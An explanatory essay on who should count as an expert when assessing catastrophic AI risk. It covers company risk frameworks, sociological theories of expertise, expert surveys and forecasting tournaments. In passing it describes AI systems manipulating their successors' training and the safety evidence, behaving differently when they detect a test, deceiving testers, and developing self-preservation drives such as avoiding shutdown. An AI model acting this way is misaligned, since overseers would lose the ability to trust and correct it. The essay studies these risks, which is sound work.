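# Who should count as an expert when assessing catastrophic risk from AI

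## How catastrophic risk from AI is assessed, and what being an expert means

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Several AI companies now publish assessments of this risk for their own models, and research groups, governments and international bodies produce others. A company assessing its newest model could consult the engineers who built it, a biologist who has handled dangerous pathogens, a forecaster with a good record, a hospital manager, or a random sample of citizens. Most assessments so far come from technical specialists, meaning people who build, study or test AI systems professionally. The AI industry employs or funds many of these specialists. Whether other people should take part depends on what an assessment involves and what it means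 to be an expert.

### What counts as catastrophic

Organisations differ widely on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the company manages the most severe risks, reserves the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold: a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other hazardous industries, gives several million deaths as an example, along with severe disruption of the social and political order.

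The threshold for calling a harm catastrophic affects who can be an expert. Accident investigators, insurers and emergency doctors have dealt with and learned from events that killed fifty people. Nobody has seen an AI system kill millions, so for the larger harms assessors have to reason from theory, analogy and smaller failures. Comparing two estimates of catastrophic risk also requires knowing which threshold each one uses.

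### The five stages of an assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and divides AI risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Mitigation means reducing a risk, not assessing it. Koessler and Schuett, working from the same standard, count only identification, analysis and evaluation as assessment. That definition is too narrow for deciding who should take part, because the choice of question shapes everything after it and someone has to check the finished work. A full assessment therefore has five stages: framing the question, identifying ways harm could happen, estimating likelihood and severity, judging what is acceptable, and checking the quality of the work.

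The framing of a risk assessment determines which systems and harms the assessors examine. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report set out three "threat models", or routes to catastrophe. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings (AI systems with harmful aims in positions of trust), automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks were not a core threat model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called that odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough. OpenAI does include them, along with weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. No test of a model could show which company's list is right, because that depends on how bad a harm must be to qualify and on whose losses count.

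At the second stage, assessors look for ways in which harm could come about. Koessler and Schuett recommend two techniques. In scenario analysis, people imagine how the future might unfold and examine each version for risks. In the fishbone method, they start from a disaster and keep asking how it might have occurred. Anthropic, for example, describes a scenario in which AI systems working inside an AI company manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Thinking of that scenario requires knowing how AI companies operate. Other harms could arise in places where few AI researchers have ever worked, such as the control room of a water company, where the staff know which manual overrides still function and which alarms everyone ignores.

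Estimating likelihood and severity is the stage that most resembles laboratory science. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testing this requires people who can draw out the model's full abilities, and biologists who can tell whether its instructions would work. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and methods may bring out more later. Getting from a test score to a probability of catastrophe also requires estimating how many people would try to create such a threat, and how many of those would fail for reasons unrelated to AI. For these forecasts, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements that lets participants remain anonymous.

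Someone then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic commits to explaining in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because staff could not rule it out. This approach leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. How many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger is a question of values, and training in biology or computer science gives little guidance on it.

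The last stage is to check the assessment itself. Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, where they disagree, and whether the company had good reason to withhold what it did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 report (METR, 2026). A good reviewer of AI evaluations knows how they go wrong, but it is less clear who is best placed to notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

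### Who assesses AI risk at the end of 2026

AI companies do much of the risk assessment themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the current version of its policy, which requires a new report every three to six months. The company's subject-matter experts write the draft, colleagues criticise it, trusted outsiders usually comment, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject. When OpenAI looks for new risks, it also draws, where it sees fit, on academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies and government agencies, but the framework does not list ordinary citizens among these sources.

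Outside evaluators provide a second layer of assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which cooperated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies from the outside. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of external testers, and gave three companies failing grades.

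Governments and international bodies contribute guidance and summaries of the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite technical guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute and frameworks from the European Commission, China's Cyberspace Administration and the US standards agency NIST. They also cite the latest international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which describes where specialists agree. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. Researchers survey experts on where AI is heading and how dangerous it may become, and Koessler and Schuett listed seven such surveys in 2023.

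Anthropic's rules for choosing an outside reviewer show what the industry tends to mean by an expert. Reviewers must have significant experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, and should understand how such tests can mislead. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they need reasons of their own to be candid. The rules do not require independence from the AI field, and a historian of industrial accidents or a public-health official would not meet the requirement for testing experience.

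### Three kinds of expertise

The most widely used vocabulary for these differences comes from two sociologists of science, Collins and Evans. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they wanted a way to recognise the knowledge of people who are not certified scientists without concluding that everyone is an expert on everything.

Contributory expertise is enough skill to work in a field and contribute to it. A researcher has contributory expertise in AI evaluation if they design and run a test for whether a model will deceive its overseers, then publish a better version. The same researcher may have none in virology, even if the test concerns viruses.

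Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss and question its work without being able to do it. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with the project's director, Barry Barish. Barish maintained that a small prototype had already shown that the team could control noise in the full-sized machine. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the same configuration. Barish conceded that it had not, and that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he considered such noise a matter of routine engineering. A journalist who has covered AI companies for years might likewise ask a good question about a test they could not run, such as whether the testers gave a model the tools that its users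 will have. Collins and Evans add that peer review would be impossible without this ability, since reviewers regularly judge work they could not have done. The same ability matters in the final stage of a risk assessment, which is a form of peer review.

Experience-based expertise is reliable knowledge that people gain by living or working with something, without formal credentials. The standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. Collins and Evans, drawing on Brian Wynne's research, report that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on the fells, in some respects more than the government scientists, who were reluctant to listen. In an example from AI, Desmond Patton and colleagues asked people to label Twitter posts that might predict offline violence. Community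 members recognised references to gang conflict that graduate students in social work missed, even after community members had trained the students.

This third kind overlaps with the first. The farmers had contributory expertise because they could add to the science of sheep on contaminated land, but they had no certificate. Collins and Evans also reject the phrase "lay expertise", because people like the farmers form small specialist groups and are not spread through the population. Using a chatbot or standing to lose from a disaster does not by itself make someone an expert on AI risk in this sense.

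Combining different kinds of knowledge also requires someone to learn another group's language. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to do this, and that this side is then responsible for combining what both know. In Cumbria, that responsibility fell to the scientists. On an AI panel with a virologist, a model tester and a hospital manager, it would fall to whoever writes the report. If nobody on the panel can follow all three, the report will present their knowledge in separate chapters without combining it.

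### Knowledge, a record and authority

People also use "expert" to make three different claims about someone: that the person knows a subject, has a record of being right, or ought to decide. Often these aren't all true of the same person. A virologist may know a pathogen thoroughly but never have made a forecast that anyone scored, and a forecaster with an excellent record may be unable to design a test of an AI model.

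An advantage of a track record is that outsiders can check it. Collins and Evans say that people with very little scientific understanding can judge whether someone has made unreliable claims before, whether a claim is consistent, and whether it is worryingly self-serving. It is fair to ask any company that assesses its own product whether its claims are self-serving. For AI catastrophe, though, a track record can only be indirect evidence. The event has not happened, so nobody has a history of predicting it correctly, and supporters of any forecaster must argue that skill on other questions carries over to this one.

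The authority to make a decision needs a justification separate from expertise. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) distinguishes a technical phase of public decisions, when people try to establish facts, from a political phase, when they settle preferences and priorities. The two can happen at the same time. People earn a say in the technical phase through relevant expertise or experience, and have one in the political phase because the outcome affects them. On this account, policy-makers may go against expert advice, but may not misrepresent it or exaggerate how much experts disagreed. Decisions about releasing AI models fit neither phase well, because the people with the final say at Anthropic and OpenAI have it through their position in the company.

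The two phases meet when someone frames the question, and the wording can decide who counts as an expert. Collins and colleagues suggest that the government scientists in Cumbria saw their problem as one of radioactive half-lives, soils and vegetation, which left nothing for a farmer to add. If they had asked about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been obvious people to consult. Something similar could easily happen with AI. Security testers are the experts if the question is whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but if it is how many patients would die during a week without that network, nurses and hospital managers know things that the testers do not.

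### How machine-learning researchers use the word

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, studied how computer science, the field that supplies most technical specialists, chooses its own experts. They searched dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer-science publications, for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert", "expert knowledge" and "non-expert". The full list of terms returned 712 publications. They cut these to 112 by dropping terms that brought in irrelevant papers and keeping only papers about developing a machine-learning system or a component of one, which excluded books, theses, reviews and position papers. For each paper, they recorded how its authors defined expertise, when experts or non-experts took part, and what they did.

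In 51 of the 112 papers, the authors gave no explicit definition of an expert, and in 29 of those Díaz and Smith could not infer one. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Authors who gave a basis for expertise tended to name education or professional standing (42 papers). Some also valued job experience, such as that of doctors who had treated sepsis, but authors rarely looked beyond the credentialed professions. The Patton study was one of the few exceptions.

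In their review, Díaz and Smith also counted 84 instances in which experts supplied data or explained facts about their field, and four in which they helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. So developers mostly brought experts in after making those decisions themselves.

This evidence concerns habits in building AI systems and does not show how anyone chooses the members of a risk panel. The search covered only the titles of English-language papers, and Díaz and Smith call their results a snapshot. But people trained in this field write many of the risk assessments. If they bring the same habits to that work, they will seek outside knowledge mainly from people with degrees, and mainly at the third stage, after the framing is fixed.

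### Five positions on who should take part

Some people think technical specialists should lead the assessment because those who build, study and test AI systems understand them best. Others would rely, at least for probabilities, on people with a measured record of accurate prediction, including the generalists known as superforecasters. A third group follows Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who developed the idea of "post-normal science" for urgent decisions with uncertain facts, disputed values and high stakes. This group wants an "extended peer community" of specialists from several fields and affected or concerned people to judge the quality of the work. A fourth group would bring more academic disciplines into the assessment itself and give the public a say over how much risk is acceptable. A fifth would assign each stage of the assessment to the people whose knowledge or stake in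 the outcome fits it.

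## The case for relying on technical specialists

The argument for leaving risk assessment to technical specialists is that the main questions about catastrophic risk are technical, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether a test would reveal that it could. On this view, judging the answers takes skill that people acquire slowly, and people without it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so those who have it should do the assessing. Each premise is true of some parts of an assessment and doubtful for others.

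### Are the main questions technical?

Many technical specialists are clearly experts on catastrophic risk from AI. A company that wants to know whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test has to ask people who run such tests, because years of experience in insurance or medicine don't prepare someone to answer that question.

The dangers that AI experts list go well beyond how models behave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. Even with pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks,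 environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

Skill in testing models is directly relevant to assessing dangerous capabilities and weapons, but it is little help in estimating how much unemployment a country can absorb or when a concentration of power becomes irreversible. A defender of specialists might answer that such harms belong to economic policy, and that a threshold of $100 billion includes much ordinary economic damage. The point about the threshold is fair, but leaving those harms out would still be a decision about framing.

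### How long does the skill take to acquire?

Harry Collins's experience suggests that learning a science by talking to its practitioners takes a long time. After nearly ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, he passed an "imitation game", in which judges read written answers and try to tell a real member of a group from a pretender. Even then, Collins and Evans report that the rules banned mathematical questions and that someone had to edit out obvious differences of style. Collins did not think that passing gave him the right to overrule the physicists, who had to take responsibility for whether their machine would work.

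Specialists know some things that are not in any textbook. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his early, disputed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. An outsider who found the paper would see nothing wrong with it. Physicists in the field ignored it, but only someone who had spent time with them would know that. A newcomer to AI risk has the same difficulty, because many papers look equally scientific and a reader needs contact with researchers to learn which ones they take seriously.

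Careers in AI are often short, however. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that the academic researchers, the most experienced group, had worked professionally in machine learning for a median of about five years. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the initial stage of building a model, when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and set off a public argument about human extinction, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). A weekend of briefings can't provide that experience, but a biologist or an accident investigator who worked alongside model testers for a few years could probably learn enough to question them well.

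Skill can also go out of date. Collins and Evans partly blame scientists with outdated expertise for South African President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. Knowledge of AI systems probably goes out of date faster than knowledge of viruses, so a distinguished career in AI is weaker evidence of current skill than it would be in other fields.

### Can outsiders judge the answers?

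Collins and Evans describe two public tests that misled people. In one, a train crashed into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel and left it undamaged. In the other, a plane carrying a new kerosene meant to reduce the risk of fire burst into flames as it hit the ground. Most witnesses did not know how to interpret what they saw, though the meaning of each test seemed obvious. Collins and Evans think the public might have been better served had a narrow group of experts interpreted the tests. A video of an AI model deceiving its testers could mislead in the same way, because viewers cannot see how hard the testers pushed the model or how many uneventful runs they left out.

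Strong personal experience is not a substitute for technical expertise. Some parents saw their children develop symptoms of autism shortly after the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) and concluded that the vaccine was the cause. Collins and Evans argue that neither this experience nor the parents' large stake in the question gave them grounds to dispute the medical researchers about causation.

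Distance from the research can also make people too confident. Scientists at the centre of a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments, so they become certain more slowly than colleagues further away, who read simplified accounts. Sociologists of science sum this up as "distance lends enchantment". Very confident views about AI catastrophe, whether alarmed or dismissive, therefore deserve some suspicion when they come from people far from the research.

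Outsiders can often spot inconsistent or self-serving claims, and the case for relying on specialists depends on outsiders having some ability of this kind. A minister with no way of telling good answers from bad would also be unable to identify good specialists, and so could not sensibly appoint a panel.

### Where participation should stop

Collins and Evans developed their "third wave" argument to say who should take part in technical judgements. They divide the social study of science into three periods, a division they admit is crude. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts took scientists' authority for granted, often even outside the scientists' own fields. From the early 1970s, sociologists showed that experiments and theories alone do not settle scientific disputes, and that people without certificates can have relevant knowledge. This work gave good reasons to widen participation in technical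 decisions but no reason to limit it. Collins and Evans call the question of where the limit should be the "problem of extension". They answer that participation should extend as far as real expertise, certified or not, and no further.

Under that rule, the sheep farmers of Cumbria count as experts but most scientists don't. Collins and Evans use the term "core-set" for the people whose experiments or theories bear directly on a scientific dispute, who may number only a dozen. When a decision has to be made, they consider other scientists indistinguishable from ordinary citizens, and they say that the idea of general scientific authority has often done damage. On this view, a professor of computer vision has no special standing on whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. A government that asks "AI experts" about AI risk, whatever their specialty, is relying on the kind of general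 authority that Collins and Evans reject.

They wrote mainly about decisions that cannot wait for scientists to agree. Politicians then have to choose their experts before anyone knows who is right, and governments dealing with AI are now in the same position.

The limit on participation applies only to the technical phase of a decision. Anyone with a stake still has a say in the political phase, which Collins and colleagues say should always have priority in a democracy. In that phase, they add, citizens can express a preference through a vote or a survey, or appoint someone to speak for them. In the technical phase, experts have to respond to changing details, so only someone equally expert can replace them.

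In one imaginary case, strong gravitational waves, which physicists have good reason to think do not exist, would cause cancer in people living near power lines. The threat of cancer would not make the waves any more likely, so the physicists should not change their estimate. Politicians might still reasonably take precautions against a possibility that the physicists consider too remote to study. Similarly, an AI specialist may be the best person to estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but has no special knowledge of whether 1% is low enough.

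People often present a political aim as a technical claim. Collins and colleagues discuss the campaign against sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the sea. Everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological damage than disposal on land. But some opponents may have cared chiefly about keeping the sea pure, a legitimate aim that no measurement of pollution could refute. Specialists can make a similar mistake if they report that a model is "safe" without saying how much danger they were willing to accept.

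Someone also has to decide which fields a technical question involves. Collins and colleagues consider this a technical judgement, but they concede that politicians and experts have not always made it well. They would give the job to experts in the subject together with social scientists who understand how science works, a group they call "the Owls". So although their theory is designed to limit participation, it does not let specialists alone decide whose expertise is relevant.

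### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives a different reason for caution about outsiders. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested this and found no such effect. In Ballantyne's view, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks at least one of these. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about other fields, but not to their investigating them.

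Ballantyne also discusses "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Working out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on geology, climatology and oceanography as well as the study of fossils. Most questions about AI catastrophe are of this kind, so his argument does not support leaving them to AI researchers alone. The chance that someone will use AI to cause a deadly epidemic depends on the model, the biology of the pathogen, how many people want to do such a thing, and how well hospitals and governments respond. An AI researcher who confidently gives a single figure for that chance is trespassing on several other fields.

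Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing and thinks each seldom works. Trespassers may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but they usually know too little about it to be sure. They may say that their own evidence settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why the debate continues. Or they may say that their skills carry over, which does sometimes happen. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted better when the experimenters changed the depth. But Ballantyne finds that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people may not notice when this happens.

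In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman draws on both mathematics and biology to explain why he doubts that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. He is well placed to judge whether an AI-written proof contains a new concept or only applies known methods very quickly. But he has to rely on other people's accounts for his analogy with biology, where researchers can make many of the components of life but have not assembled a living cell from simple chemicals. His mathematical argument deserves more weight, though it cannot settle how far AI systems could automate AI research, because much of that research requires engineering rather than new mathematics.

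Experts can avoid speaking beyond their competence by learning the other relevant field or by making conditional claims. A model tester might say that if a novice obtained the right materials, the model would save the novice several months, and leave a biologist or a police officer to judge how likely a novice is to obtain them. Such statements are more modest than a single probability of disaster and easier for other experts to check.

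Levy and Varley take a less strict view in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that trespassers must know whom to defer to and must take the existing debate very seriously. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the more basic problem of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. There is no agreed answer in AI safety, because two groups of specialists each have reasons to regard the other as trespassers.

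### Builders and safety researchers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks that people who build AI are often the wrong experts on its dangers. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he points out that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and have no specific training in safety. He compares them to an expert on cement, who may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also dismisses the opinions of complete outsiders, arguing that cancer patients listen to oncologists, not to lawyers or business executives.

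Yampolskiy's comparison of AI safety researchers to oncologists and people who plan emergency exits is weaker than it seems. Oncologists have seen which patients recovered, and exit planners can study past fires. Safety researchers have studied many smaller failures of AI systems, but nobody has been able to check a theory of AI extinction against an actual case. Yampolskiy also writes that a sharp person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. By that standard, anyone who reads it and disagrees lacks ability, so agreement among safety researchers no longer counts as evidence for their view.

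Critics say that many safety researchers know too little about real systems. Yampolskiy reports the complaint that leading figures in the field do not write code, and replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. That is true of the general danger, but estimating how likely a particular failure is, or judging whether a proposed safeguard would work, takes more detailed knowledge.

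The computer scientist Michael Littman raised a related objection in a 2015 interview, comparing the design of safeguards against AI as capable as humans to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that AI systems are already in use and that safety research can develop alongside them. Their reply is stronger now that safety researchers run many of their experiments on the most capable models available. Littman's objection still applies to claims about systems very different from today's.

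The dispute became public in September 2026, when Coxon left Anthropic and accused his former employers of racing towards self-improving AI and risking human extinction. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other AI researchers supported the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Security experts argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic, according to *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026). Coxon had built AI himself, so the dispute did not simply divide worried safety researchers from relaxed builders. A government that decided to follow the technical specialists would still have had to choose between the AI researchers and the security experts.

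### What Field's survey found

Severin Field tried to find out why AI experts disagree so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Many did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

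Field also found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group also tended to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved system and that catastrophic risks are overstated, the two points on which the groups differed most sharply.

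| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

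All three groups leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, and 77% of the whole sample agreed. Many respondents who thought others exaggerated the danger therefore still thought it was worth studying.

The figures for safety researchers are very uncertain. These researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also supported Field's study. Their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Seven people mostly from one fellowship cannot represent a profession. The response rate was also low, and people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

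Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity with the term would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more about safety and learn its terms. Field gave each respondent a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and opinions hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need better information.

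Knowing a field's vocabulary is not a very good measure of competence either. About 41% of all respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model, and safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine-learning concepts like this one. Each group knew more about its own subject, as one would expect of specialists.

### Why the averages are not neutral

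Safety researchers may give higher estimates of AI risk than builders because of who enters each field, rather than what they learn there. People who already worry about AI have a reason to enter safety research, while people who expect great benefits have a reason to build it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If those 100 all move into safety research and the rest build AI, the average estimate will be 30% among safety researchers and 2% among builders. A newspaper could then report that safety experts consider catastrophe fifteen times as likely as builders do, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

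Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5%. Self-selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the surveys differed in wording and answer format, took place more than two years apart, and sampled different populations. But treating the Harvard audience as a sample of informed opinion would still have been very misleading.

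Builders also have a financial reason for bias, since their salaries and shares may depend on the technology. Yampolskiy emphasizes this, and acknowledges that he, as a safety researcher, would benefit if his own field flourished. But a financial stake does not reliably make people play down the danger. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Field's survey, industry respondents disagreed even more strongly than safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time, although both groups were small.

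Specialists can reply that choosing a career because of a belief doesn't make the belief false. People who think epidemics are dangerous are more likely to become epidemiologists, and nobody concludes from this that epidemiologists are wrong about epidemics. Members of the public who volunteer to discuss AI risk also select themselves, so they are no more neutral. Specialists can also point out that much of their work does not depend on the average opinion of any group. If one team reports that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a team with the opposite view of AI risk can repeat the test.

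This reply works well for measurements of what a model can do, but much less well for the probability of extinction. No experiment determines that probability, so specialists have to rely on judgement, which is where selection does most harm. Yampolskiy himself accepts that both sides are biased, and suggests that impartial juries of scientists from outside the field could evaluate the evidence for particular claims. On Collins and Evans's account, a scientist from another field starts with no more authority than any other citizen, so they would ask how such jurors could follow the evidence.

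## The case for forecasters with a proven record

A government that cannot choose between specialists who disagree could ask who has made accurate predictions before. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and the economist Ezra Karger have built a research programme on that idea. They treat a measured record of accurate prediction as better evidence of expertise than a degree, a job title or the respect of colleagues.

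The programme grew out of government-funded forecasting tournaments. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, volunteers without special credentials predicted world events. Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the volunteers' forecasts were as accurate as those of experts in some fields, and perhaps more so. The best volunteers became known as superforecasters. They earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that would be answered within about two years, and these are much shorter-range and more familiar than questions about AI catastrophe.

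In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want to combine specialists with generalists, though they admit that nobody yet knows the right mix. They would give "louder voices in policy debates" to people who have shown that they can predict well, ask revealing questions or write explanations that improve other people's forecasts.

### How a record becomes a score

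Organisers score a forecast once the outcome is clear. One common measure, the Brier score, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is q but report p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

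Brier scores work badly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case the scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. That difference would be too small to notice among their scores on ordinary questions, even though the first forecaster thinks extinction is a hundred times more likely.

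Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against real outcomes, called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide very accurate forecasters into teams at random, and each team predicts the median answer of another team. Organisers can score the predictions within days, even for a question about 2100. They argue that, with the right rules, each team does best by thinking hard and reporting its honest view, because it expects the other team to do the same. But the method rewards agreement, so if all the forecasters share a blind spot, they will still predict each other very well. Karger and his co-authors accept that the measure is imperfect and would trust it only where it also helps to predict real outcomes.

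### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, Tetlock, Karger and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, they made forecasts, gave written reasons for them and refined them in teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

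In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the main results of the tournament, in which a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Karger is research director of the institute, which studies how to improve forecasts on important public questions.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
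|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI specialists only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

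Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

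Some participants who commented on the announcement had a simpler explanation. They complained that discussion took place in written threads, feedback could take more than a week, and everything took longer than expected. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. The dropout rate was 51% among the specialists and 19% among the superforecasters.

The choice of specialists also affected the results. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* advertised the tournament on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that has put a great deal of money and effort into preventing human extinction. About 42% of the specialists had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the specialists' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% therefore partly reflects a difference between communities, and another set of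 specialists might have given a lower figure.

### How accurate were they?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that on these questions, superforecasters, who have a proven forecasting record, were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

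Both groups underestimated AI. The institute looked at the probabilities they had given to the progress that AI systems actually made on four tests.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
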